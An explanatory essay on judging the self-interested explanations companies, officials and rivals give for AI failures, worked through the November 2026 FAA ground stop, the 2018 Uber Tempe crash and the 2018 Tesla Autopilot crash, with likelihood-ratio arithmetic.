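# Evidentiary standards for interested parties' claims about why an AI failed

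## What an interested claim about an AI failure is, and how much it can prove

When an AI system fails, the first people to explain why usually have a stake in the answer. The company that built the system gives its account, then perhaps a firm that supplied a part, then a competitor or somebody's lawyer. These people often know more about the failure than anyone else, so ignoring them is a poor policy, but their stake in the answer is a reason not to simply take their word. The same problem arises with crashes of self-driving cars, a mistaken fingerprint match, lawsuits over deaths, drug trials that manufacturers paid for, research papers on rivals' models, and AI companies' reports on their own security incidents. The outages that hit the United States in November 2026 show the problem at an early stage, when everybody was offering explanations before anyone had established a cause.

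### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's email and chat services went down worldwide on Thursday, November 12. On Friday afternoon, radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centers that direct high-altitude flights for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA halted nearly all departures for about five hours, the longest nationwide ground stop since September 11, 2001. On Monday, JPMorgan Chase's systems failed for hours. That night, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin offered a theory on Fox News: "I believe that it's the SI." *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that SI, short for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

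According to the fuller quotation in Tangermann's *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI* (2026), Mullin got this belief from "one guy in the tech industry", whom he would not name. The man's idea was that programs able to write and repair their own code move too fast for the older systems around them. Mullin added, "That kind of makes sense to me."

Transport officials had already said the opposite. In *Mullin floated superintelligence*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed "contractor error or a faulty piece of equipment", and that the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, saw "zero evidence of anything AI-related". They were responding to a suspicion about SMART, an $875 million AI tool that recommends schedules and routes. The FAA had extended it to the airspace of all 22 centers three days before the ground stop. On the night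 of the outage, Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at NYU and long-standing critic of the AI industry, mentioned the rollout and the outage together in *What could possibly go wrong?* (2026). Duffy said there was "no possible way" SMART had affected the day's events, according to *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026), Bot Mutiny's digest of press reports. SMART's vendor, Air Space Intelligence, also denied a connection.

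Duffy also said, "We haven't determined what the fault was." On Tuesday, the day after Mullin's interview, an FAA spokesperson said the agency had "not yet determined the root cause". So one cabinet secretary had raised the theory that AI caused the fault, and another had ruled out an AI tool, when neither knew what had happened.

### Who counts as interested

An interested party is anyone who gains or loses depending on which explanation of a failure other people accept. Here, an explanation is a causal claim, made after the failure, that a particular factor caused it.

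Parties have different stakes in how an AI failure is explained. A maker wants to protect its sales and limit its legal liability, so it benefits most if the user was at fault. A supplier benefits most if the fault lies in someone else's part or in how the customer set up the supplier's part. Competitors gain if the problem is specific to a rival's design, but lose if the public decides that the whole technology is dangerous. A plaintiff needs a cause that the defendant controlled, while the defendant benefits from almost any other cause. Experts take on some of the stake of whichever party pays them.

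An interest need not be financial. A campaigner wants the failure to fit his or her warnings. Marcus had predicted this sort of breakdown for years, and told Lichtenberg that he had "the same intuition as Mullin's contact" and doubted that the companies were being candid. He had also spent almost 48 hours stuck at Newark, partly because of the ground stop. Officials can have an interest too. After the outage, Duffy nearly doubled his funding request for the FAA, to $50 billion, as Funk reported in *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026), and an explanation that blames ancient equipment would help justify that request.

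It helps to assess interest claim by claim rather than judge the person's character. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, holds an upgrade contract worth $1.7 billion and potentially $3.5 billion (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). It has every reason to care whether the fault was in its own work, but no reason to misstate which Arkansas town the work was in.

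### Kinds of cause

People who disagree about why something failed are often using "cause" in different senses. A but-for cause is a factor without which the failure would not have happened. For example, an AI agent working on a software company's live database might delete customers' records while clearing out old test records. The customers' records would have survived if the agent had not issued the delete command, or if it had lacked permission to delete live data, so the command and the permission are both but-for causes. Every failure has many but-for causes, and the but-for test does not rank them.

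A contributing cause is one of several factors that together caused the failure or made it more likely. If AI played a part in that week's bank outages, it looks like a contributing cause. Forlini reported in *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) that AI models were finding security flaws so fast that technical staff were rushing out repairs. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched repairs to the bank outages and to another outage at the National Security Agency. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, told Forlini that staff "don't always have time to fully test every update". More repairs with less testing should mean more bad repairs. It is much harder to tell whether a given bank would have stayed up without AI, and nobody in Forlini's article does. Chase blamed a software bug, and an FBI official pointed to a software release the bank had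 rolled out that Monday. All of these explanations could be true of one outage if the release was a hurried repair that contained the bug.

The other distinction comes from lawsuits over toxic substances. General causation means that a factor can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation means that it did so in this instance. Mullin's contact made a general claim, that self-repairing programs can overwhelm slow older systems. Even if that is true, it doesn't show what happened on the FAA's network on November 13. To support a specific claim, somebody would have to find such a program on that network and trace the flood of messages to it.

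The suspicion about SMART was specific, but little supported it except timing. The router explanation had closer timing, because the flood of connection attempts began soon after technicians switched on a new device in El Dorado, Arkansas. It also had a mechanism, since about 1,000 attempts every four to five seconds overwhelmed older equipment. However, both facts came from officials. The denials also differed in quality. Duffy said that SMART had no connection to the core systems controllers use to track flights. If true, that rules out the most obvious way SMART could have caused the failure, and an outsider with the network plans could check it. Bedford's claim of "zero evidence" came one day after the event, and its weight depends on how thorough the search had been by then.

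### Why AI failures are hard to reconstruct

A reconstruction is an account of how a failure came about, built from records, tests and interviews. By early December several parties had offered one for the ground stop:

- On November 30 L3Harris blamed "incompatibility" between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper wire to fiber had made worse. It had asked the router's manufacturer for a software change, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). The statement did not name the manufacturer, and it came out on the eve of hearings in Congress, as Hanson noted in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026).
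- Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), whose device L3Harris had installed in El Dorado, said that the device was not a router and had worked as configured. Its chief executive, Antonio Neri, told Burke (2026), in *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*, that the device had multicasting switched on, a feature for sending one message to many receivers, which this job did not need.
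- Bedford told a House committee on December 1 that a technician had "forced it through" when the device would not configure properly, unaware of a fault in the fiber line. The quotation is from the Altoona Mirror's *FAA leader explains air disruption to Congress* (2026).
- Duffy told senators the next day that L3Harris had configured the device wrongly and that monitoring of the network was inadequate, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

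There is one real conflict in there, over whose router needs new software: HPE says not its own, and L3Harris would not tell Burke whose. Otherwise the accounts fit together quite well. Bedford's own summary was that "three different elements combined exactly at the same time". If the flood needed all of them, then each party could truthfully name an element that belonged to somebody else. L3Harris talked about routers, HPE talked about configuration, and a fact-checker could pass both statements. The government has also said that 68 similar HPE devices went in without trouble. That is some evidence that the device does not cause floods by itself, but it leaves open whether this flood could have happened without it. (It also sits awkwardly with Funk's report that another new router, in Texas, had acted up as well.)

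All of that concerned ordinary network hardware. With AI, the failure itself may not recur when the same request is repeated, because a language model typically picks each next word by a weighted random draw. Suppose the agent in the database example deletes the wrong records once in 200 runs on average. Even with nothing repaired, twenty reruns in a row would all be clean about nine times in ten, and an investigator would need around 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A vendor's report that it could not reproduce a customer's problem may therefore be very weak evidence, even if it is honest.

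The maker usually holds the evidence as well. It has the logs, the hidden instructions sent to the model with the user's request, and the exact version of the model, which it may since have altered or withdrawn. An outsider with a copy of the conversation can try it on today's version, but that does not recreate the original conditions. The record of what people did can also be incomplete. Forlini left open whether the AI tools had overstated the flaws they found, or had recommended changes in bulk to people who approved them without proper checks.

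Similarly, in the ground stop case, one of the old Cisco servers went to L3Harris's own laboratory in Florida for examination, with FAA staff on site, according to a Duffy interview that Burke quoted in *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (2026). By December 2, Duffy and L3Harris were disputing whether the company had handed over its network test logs. Still, a server can run in someone else's laboratory, while most commercial AI models run only where their makers allow it.

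### What a vendor's word is worth, in numbers

An arithmetic example with invented numbers helps show how far an interested claim should move someone who started out unsure. The example assumes that only one of two explanations is true, although in a real failure both could be.

In the deleted database example, either the customer's engineer gave the agent a wrong instruction (operator error) or the agent mishandled a correct one (model fault). Before anyone speaks, we assign operator error a probability of 0.4 and model fault 0.6. The vendor then announces that it was operator error. The vendor would say this with probability 0.95 if it were true, and with probability 0.80 if it were false, whether from calculation or from sincere wishful thinking.

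The number that matters is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.95 / 0.80, or 1.19. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

(0.4 / 0.6) × 1.19 = 0.79

Odds of 0.79 to 1 are a probability of 0.79 / 1.79, or 0.44. The vendor's announcement has raised a careful listener's probability only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.44.

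The vendor's claim still made the listener more confident that the operator was at fault. Interest lowers a claim's weight without making it false. Someone who hears "operator error" from a vendor and concludes that the model must have been at fault is mistaken. The likelihood ratio falls below 1, making the claim evidence against operator error, only if the vendor is more likely to say "operator error" when it is false than when it is true, which would be strange.

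Next, suppose that the vendor publishes a replay, which runs the same or a similar AI system again in the recorded situation with one factor changed. Here the vendor changes the engineer's instruction, and the customers' records survive. If a true claim passes such a test 90% of the time and a false one 10%, the ratio is 9, the odds rise from 0.79 to 7.1, and the probability of operator error rises to 0.88. The replay accounts for nearly all of this increase, since without the vendor's announcement it would still raise the probability from 0.40 to 0.86.

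That 10% holds only if the vendor would have published the result either way. If the vendor quietly ran five independent replays and would publish only a pass, a false claim would produce a published pass 41% of the time. The ratio would drop to about 2.4, and the listener's confidence should stop at 0.66. The published replay looks the same in both cases, so the listener has reason to ask for the full list of attempts, or for enough access to run the test independently.

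Suppose instead that the vendor had admitted a model fault. If it always gives one answer or the other, it makes this admission with probability 0.20 when the model was at fault and 0.05 when it was not. The ratio is 4, so the odds of a model fault rise from 1.5 to 6 and the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.86. The vendor has the same habits as before, but this time its unsupported claim is substantial evidence. The admission is a statement against interest, meaning a claim that harms the party making it and that the party is therefore less likely to make if it is false. US courts rely on similar reasoning when they admit certain out-of-court statements that damaged the person who made them.

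An admission is stronger evidence only if it harms the speaker's interests more than the other things they could have said. Microsoft blamed its outage on an undetected bug in its own software, together with heavier traffic and reduced server capacity, and said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had played a part. Microsoft sells AI agents, so admitting to a bug may have harmed it less than blaming them would have. Duffy's admission to the senators about L3Harris, "There should have been far better oversight," does a transportation secretary no good, so it is decent evidence that oversight was poor. It doesn't support his other claim in the same testimony, that L3Harris had misconfigured the device, because that claim moves blame away from his department. Bedford also seemed to admit a fault when he called the FAA's network "patchwork" and "archaic", but the department above him was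 asking Congress for $50 billion, so he had reason to say this whether or not the network's age had much to do with the ground stop.

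## The 2018 Uber crash: a competitor and suppliers explain a rival's failure

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software, and the software had been in control for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was traveling at 39 mph, and braked after it.

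These details come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the federal government. The investigation took 20 months, but the police, two of the car's suppliers and two of Uber's competitors had all commented publicly within nine days of the crash.

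### The first nine days

Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, spoke first, telling the San Francisco Chronicle on March 19 that a human or a computer would have found the crash "difficult to avoid" because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway" (Fortune, 2018). She was relying on video from the car and on the driver's statement that it was "like a flash" (Los Angeles Times, *Uber victim stepped suddenly in front of self-driving car, police say*, 2018). Moir had nothing obvious to gain from clearing Uber, but her evidence came from Uber's camera and employee, and her department had barely begun to investigate.

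Velodyne made the car's lidar, a rooftop sensor that measures distance with laser light. Its president, Marta Thoma Hall, said that the lidar worked as well in the dark as in daylight, and pointed to Uber's onboard computer, according to the BBC's *Sensor firm Velodyne 'baffled' by Uber self-driving death*. Several other companies were testing cars with Velodyne's sensors, so doubts about the lidar could have driven away customers other than Uber. But in an email that the Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted, Hall wrote that Velodyne could not say which sensors were on the car that evening, whether they were working, or how Uber's system made decisions.

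Aptiv had supplied the radar and camera for the XC90's standard collision-avoidance system. Its spokesman, Zach Peterson, said that Uber had disabled that system. He was open about his motive, saying that Aptiv did not want people to suspect "a failure of the technology that we supply for Volvo". Carrier Management (2018) also reported that Uber declined to comment and that Volvo would not speculate about the cause.

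Mobileye, an Intel subsidiary, had a stake both as a supplier of chips for Aptiv's system and as the developer of its own self-driving package, which was to go on sale as early as the following year. It said that its software could detect Herzberg in the police video. John Krafcik, the head of Waymo, told a convention of car dealers that Waymo's technology "would be able to handle situations like that one", but he offered no test to examine. Waymo was Uber's direct rival and had also just taken $245 million in Uber shares to settle a lawsuit, so it stood to both gain and lose from Uber's failure.

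### Mobileye's demonstration

Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, wrote in *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts* (2018) that the company had played the police video on a television monitor and fed a recording of the screen to the same software that it sold in ordinary cars. The software detected Herzberg and her bicycle about one second before impact. One part recognized their shapes, and another registered that something was occupying the road. A third, which checks whether an object stands up from the road surface, confirmed this with low confidence, and the published images show the warning. Shashua blamed the poor picture, which seems fair because the software was working from a recording of a screen.

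He also argued that deep neural networks had led "new entrants" to believe object detection was easy, and that these companies could not skip the years of work established companies had put in. Fox Business' *Uber pedestrian spotted with Mobileye software, company says* reported that Mobileye's system would have seen the pedestrian. A month later, Shashua called the death "avoidable" in Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Autonomous-Car Company That's Selling Safety First*.

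The test has several weaknesses as evidence. Mobileye knew beforehand that the clip contained a pedestrian and roughly when she appeared. Outsiders could not tell how many set-ups its engineers had tried, or whether the company would have published a miss. The vendor who publishes only a successful replay presents the same problem.

It was also a single clip, and Shashua gave no false-alarm rate. Software that reported a pedestrian in every frame would have detected Herzberg too. False alarms matter in a car that can brake by itself. Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles. A detector that wrongly triggered an emergency stop once every 1,000 miles (a hypothetical rate) would have done so about 560 times on that route. Other drivers had already run into the back of Uber's self-driving cars 25 times in 18 months. Uber later told investigators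 that it had held back the car's emergency braking because of false alarms, so Shashua had omitted the measure most relevant to that decision.

The test's worst flaw was that it could not distinguish between the possible explanations. Mobileye's software would have given the same result on that video whether Uber's software had missed Herzberg, mistaken her for something else, or recognized her correctly and failed to brake. The likelihood ratio between these explanations is therefore 1, and the demonstration should not have changed anybody's mind about why Uber's car didn't stop. It had some bearing on Moir's claim that the crash was hard to avoid, since it showed that a computer could pick out Herzberg even on a dark, degraded recording.

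Noah Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, used the same public evidence more carefully. In IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions*, he kept three possibilities open: the lidar system had never detected Herzberg, had misclassified her, or had classified her correctly but failed to predict her movements. He called any conclusion speculative. He also calculated that she had crossed about 42 feet of road before the car hit her, which takes more than ten seconds at the walking speed engineers use to time traffic signals. Even a fast runner would have needed more than three seconds, so the description "like a flash" does not fit well.

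### One second at 40 mph

Suppose that Mobileye's system had been driving and had braked the instant it detected Herzberg. Would she have lived?

A car at 40 mph travels 17.88 meters per second, so with one second to go it has 17.88 meters left. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 meters per second squared (m/s²), which is a hard stop. The square of the impact speed is the square of the starting speed, minus twice the braking rate times the distance:

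17.88² − (2 × 7 × 17.88) = 69

The square root gives an impact speed of 8.3 meters per second, or about 19 mph. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to take hold, the car covers another 5.4 meters at full speed and hits her at about 27 mph. In both cases the car detects her and still hits her, though a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a collision at 19 mph than at 39.

The same equation gives the latest moment a car can start braking and still stop in time. It is the speed divided by twice the braking rate, which here is 17.88 / 14, or 1.28 seconds before impact, so Mobileye's one second is slightly too late.

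The result depends heavily on the braking rate, and Uber had chosen the 7 m/s² limit. Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could average 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. Braking at that rate with no delay, a car going 40 mph would stop less than 20 centimeters short of her. At 43 mph, which is closer to the real car's speed at that point, it would hit her at about 11 mph.

Slowing a car can also be enough to miss someone walking across its path. Braking at 7 m/s² for that last second would have delayed the car by about 0.36 seconds, enough for Herzberg to walk perhaps another half a meter. That probably wouldn't have saved her, because the damage to the car was only slightly to one side of its center. Braking slightly earlier could have saved her. Volvo simulated how its standard system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and the system braked 1.4 seconds before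 impact. In 17 of the variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo had a product to defend, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British organization, ran a more independent test, driving the same model of Volvo at a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. Shashua may well have been right that the death was avoidable, but these later tests are much better evidence for it than the one he published.

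### What the car had recorded

In May 2018 the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* removed the premise of Mobileye's argument. Uber's sensors had registered Herzberg about six seconds before impact, roughly five seconds earlier than Mobileye's software found her on the video. The final report put the first detection at 5.6 seconds and gave the full sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
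|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane: emergency |

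Herzberg was walking steadily across the road the whole time. The software never detected this because it discarded the record of her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's human operators had trained for that situation.

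With 1.2 seconds left, the software finally calculated that a collision was coming. The car was traveling at 43 mph, so at 7 m/s² it would have had to start braking about 1.4 seconds before impact to stop in time. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so the car would have taken 1.4 seconds just to reach 7 m/s². In theory, the Volvo's brakes at full strength could still have stopped the car if applied about 1.1 seconds before impact, so the crash was "unavoidable" at that moment partly because of limits that Uber had set.

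In an emergency of this kind, Uber's software suppressed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the crash, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact. In this crash, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently only 0.2 seconds before impact.

The preliminary report had described this less precisely. It repeated Uber's statement that emergency braking was "not enabled" under computer control, and added that the system was not designed to alert the operator. Reporters then confused two braking systems. Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn't Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) said that Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking to reduce erratic behavior, but that was Uber's reason for restricting its own software. Uber had switched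 off Volvo's system because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and because the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

Vasquez, the last safeguard, told investigators that she had been watching the tablet that displayed information about the self-driving system and had not been using her phones. Police obtained Hulu records showing that her account was streaming *The Voice* until about the time of the crash, according to Claims Journal (2018). The tablet's log showed that she had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes. Video from inside the car showed her looking down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react.

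Uber had given Vasquez little help in staying attentive. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It rarely looked at footage from the cameras pointed at its operators, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the 11 months to February 2018. It had no safety division. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and Vasquez had completed this route 73 times.

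The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision and failure to deal with operators' complacency as contributing causes, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" at Uber.

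Several of these look like but-for causes. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, and Volvo's braking system might have too. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software and reported that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This was partly an admission against interest, since it implied that better software would have saved Herzberg, but it also promoted the repaired product. The replay couldn't isolate a cause because the new version differed in several ways. It remembered where an object had been, allowed for jaywalkers and no longer suppressed braking, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* mentions other changes.

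### How the early explanations held up

Moir had the least to gain of these parties, but she gave the worst explanation. Investigators who visited Mill Avenue at the same time of night found it considerably brighter than the video suggested. Four days after the crash, Tempe police put an officer in dark clothing at the roadside with a bicycle, and a colleague driving the Uber car could see her from 637 feet. The colleague knew whom to look for, a flaw this test shares with Mobileye's. The NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds is therefore safer to rely on, but even that estimate contradicts Moir. By June her own department had also found that she was wrong, concluding that an attentive operator could have avoided the crash entirely, according to Courthouse News. Moir generalized from a misleading video on the first day, which is enough to explain her error without a hidden motive.

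Campaigners for safer streets also had a stake, but their account was better supported. Streetsblog California's *Video of the Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Upends the Victim-Blaming Narrative* pointed out that Herzberg had already crossed most of the road, which the video confirmed. It also suggested that Uber's system was more dangerous per mile than human drivers, but one death is very thin evidence for a rate.

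Velodyne was right about its lidar, which registered Herzberg 5.2 seconds before impact. The car logged no sensor faults, and the problem was in how Uber's software handled the data. Hall had claimed only what her company could know. Her account left out the operator and Uber's management, but she had not offered it as a full explanation.

Aptiv's statement was also true, and it was more useful because it revealed to the public that a safeguard was missing. It was incomplete in a way that suited Aptiv. Uber decided to switch the safeguard off, but Volvo, Aptiv's customer, had given Uber the access it needed to do this automatically. Uber and Volvo both considered the two systems incompatible.

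Mobileye pointed mainly to the wrong cause. Its demonstration was about detection, but Uber's car had detected Herzberg. The software didn't keep a record of her path and wasn't allowed to brake hard, and nobody was watching the road. Shashua did write in his post that detecting and *classifying* objects was hard, and Uber's software did fail at classification. He also stressed redundancy, meaning independent backups, which became a central theme of the NTSB's report.

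An anonymous leak made the opposite error. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the technology site The Information had reported by the time of Shashua's interview that Uber's software correctly identified Herzberg as a pedestrian but failed to stop. The leak was right that detection was not the problem, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian.

### Competitors as witnesses

Competitors' explanations deserve more consideration than the Mobileye episode might suggest. Very few people can judge whether a self-driving car should have handled a particular situation, and most of them work for companies that build such cars or their parts. Mobileye had about 70% of the market for driver-assistance systems, and its technology was in 27 million cars. Excluding everyone with a commercial interest would have removed Shashua and Hall from the discussion but kept Moir.

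Competitors and suppliers also have a motive to find what the maker would rather keep quiet. In March 2018 Uber wasn't commenting and Volvo wouldn't speculate. Goodall said that Uber had been known to hide data from investigators with warrants. To protect its own reputation, Aptiv publicly disclosed the disabled safety system about two months before the NTSB did.

Aptiv's claim was also easy to check, since the system was either on or off and Uber, Volvo or the NTSB could have exposed a lie at once. That made lying risky, so a listener could reasonably give Aptiv's claim much more weight than Krafcik's confidence in Waymo, which nobody could test.

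The argument against trusting competitors is that they tend to look for causes they can sell a solution to. Shashua's post never mentions Vasquez, although the police had already released video of her looking down. None of the companies discussed tired or bored test operators, or how Uber supervised them. They may not have known about these problems. But Waymo and Mobileye also had test programs, and blaming human inattention would have raised questions about the whole industry. Shashua openly worried that more such incidents could "spur reactive regulation".

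The agreement between Velodyne and Mobileye is also weaker evidence than it looks. Both blamed Uber's technology because that explanation suited them, even though they had reason to disagree about sensors, since Velodyne sold lidar and Mobileye was building prototypes that drove with cameras alone. Thatcham's test supports Volvo's simulation more than another supplier's endorsement would have, because Thatcham had no car to sell.

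Mobileye's idea of running different software on the same scene was a good one. In a fair version of the test, testers outside Mobileye would mix the original recordings from Uber's cameras into many hours of ordinary night driving, without telling Mobileye where in the footage the crash was. Mobileye would fix its settings in advance. The testers would count the false alarms, record when the software ordered the car to brake, and publish the result whatever it was. Even this would show only what Mobileye's system could do, and explaining what Uber's had done required Uber's logs. Uber gave those to the NTSB, whose rules let companies help to establish the facts. Uber and Volvo took part in the investigation, but Mobileye, Aptiv and Velodyne did not.

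## The 2018 Tesla crash at Mountain View: keeping companies out of the analysis

Five days after the Uber crash in Tempe, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple, was driving to work on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. His Tesla Model X was on Autopilot, which steers the car within its lane and maintains a set speed or following distance. The driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. At 9:27 a.m. the car moved left into the gore, the paved triangle between the highway and an exit lane, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph. Huang died in the hospital that afternoon.

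The NTSB made Tesla a party to its investigation, which allowed the company's engineers to help establish the facts. The agency expelled Tesla less than three weeks after the crash for publicly explaining the cause.

### Three statements in two weeks

Tesla was cautious at first. On March 27 it wrote that it did not yet know what had caused the crash and that, out of respect for the family's privacy, it would share no more details until the investigation was over. *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018) gives a timeline of what followed.

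Three days later, Tesla said that Autopilot had been on, that the car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel for the last six seconds, and that it had given him several visual warnings and one audible warning earlier in the drive. The Los Angeles Times (2018) also quoted Tesla as saying that Huang had about five seconds and 150 meters of clear view of the barrier but did nothing, and that the damage was worse because nobody had replaced the crash attenuator, a collapsible cushion in front of the barrier, after an earlier accident. Tesla had lost almost a quarter of its market value in five weeks, partly because of this crash, so it had a large financial stake in the explanation.

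On April 10, after Huang's family had hired lawyers and spoken to a local television station, Tesla said in a statement printed by Fortune (2018) that "the only way for this accident to have occurred" was if Huang had not been paying attention, "despite the car providing multiple warnings to do so". Tesla added that Huang had used Autopilot at that exact location despite telling his family it was unreliable there. It also said that liability depended on a broken promise, "and there was none here".

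Safety campaigners objected immediately. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the claim "shocking", according to IndustryWeek's *Tesla Criticized for Blaming Autopilot Death on Driver*. Law scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in *Tesla's Fatal Crash* (2018) that Tesla was blaming the driver and the attenuator while praising the system that had apparently steered the car into it.

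### How Tesla left the investigation

The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described Tesla's removal from the investigation in a letter to its chief executive, Elon Musk (NTSB, 2018). Sumwalt had phoned Musk on April 6, after Tesla released crash data, to explain that parties must not publish such information. Musk replied that Tesla would like to remain a party. On April 11 the agency learned that Tesla had issued a new statement without consulting it. Sumwalt objected that the statement was incomplete and analytical and that it speculated about the cause of the crash. He phoned Musk that day to tell him that Tesla was no longer a party to the investigation.

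Tesla said that it had left the investigation voluntarily on April 10, but it announced this only late at night on April 11. Korosec (2018) reported in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* that the withdrawal was meant to pre-empt expulsion. Sumwalt's version is easier to believe because he described the conversations in a letter that he was about to make public, addressed to the other person who had taken part in them.

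When the NTSB announced the expulsion on April 12, Sumwalt said that uncoordinated releases of incomplete information did not improve safety or serve the public. Later that day, Tesla accused the NTSB of being "more concerned with press headlines than actually promoting safety". Tesla said that the agency had itself released incomplete information while trying to stop the company from "telling all the facts", and promised to complain to Congress.

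Tesla had a reasonable grievance. The ban on releases applied to Tesla but not to Huang's family or their lawyers. The investigation took 23 months, which is a long time for a company to leave an accusation unanswered. Still, Tesla had agreed to the ban, and it could have left the investigation before blaming Huang.

Tesla also used the April 12 statement to defend Autopilot in general. It said that American roads had one death per 86 million miles, compared with one per 320 million miles in Teslas with Autopilot hardware. The first figure covers every vehicle on the road, including much older ones, and the second includes miles that people drove with Autopilot switched off. Even a fair comparison wouldn't have explained this crash, because Autopilot could prevent many deaths and still have steered Huang into a barrier.

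### Tesla's account and the car's data

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the crash from the car's logs. Autopilot steered the car left into the gore 5.9 seconds and 560 feet before impact. Two seconds later, it no longer detected a vehicle ahead and began accelerating from 62 mph toward the 75 mph that Huang had set. The added speed increased the car's kinetic energy by about 31% by the time it crashed. Huang did not brake or steer, and the collision warning and emergency brakes did not react because Tesla had designed them to detect vehicles.

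Most of Tesla's individual claims hold up reasonably well against this record:

| Tesla's claim | The NTSB's evidence |
|---|---|
| The car did not detect Huang's hands for six seconds | Correct, but the sensor measures turning force and can miss a hand resting on the wheel |
| The car gave multiple warnings | Two visual alerts, one followed by a sound, in the last 19 minutes; none as the car crossed the gore |
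| Huang had a clear view for five seconds and 150 meters | Consistent with the logs, but Autopilot had already begun steering out of the lane |
| The damaged attenuator made the crash worse | Correct: with a working one, Huang would most likely have survived |
| Inattention was the only way the crash could have happened | Inattention was part of the probable cause, and so was Autopilot's steering |

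Tesla did not mention that Autopilot had steered the car toward the barrier and then sped up. Its April statement also dropped the words "earlier in the drive", so a reader could easily think the car had warned Huang about the barrier.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Autopilot steering into the gore because of its limitations, and Huang failing to respond. It attributed his failure to distraction, probably by a game on his phone, and to relying too much on Autopilot. It listed Tesla's poor monitoring of drivers' attention as a contributing cause. It also held the California Highway Patrol and Caltrans, the state's transportation department, responsible for making Huang's injuries worse, because the Highway Patrol had failed to report the broken attenuator and Caltrans was slow to repair such equipment.

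Taken literally, Tesla's "only way" sentence means that the crash would not have happened but for Huang's inattention, which is probably true. Huang had corrected similar swerves within two seconds on two earlier mornings, and this time he had nearly six. But Autopilot's turn was also a but-for cause, because a distracted Huang would probably have reached his office if the car had stayed in its lane. Tesla showed that inattention was necessary for the crash, then wrote as if that settled who was responsible.

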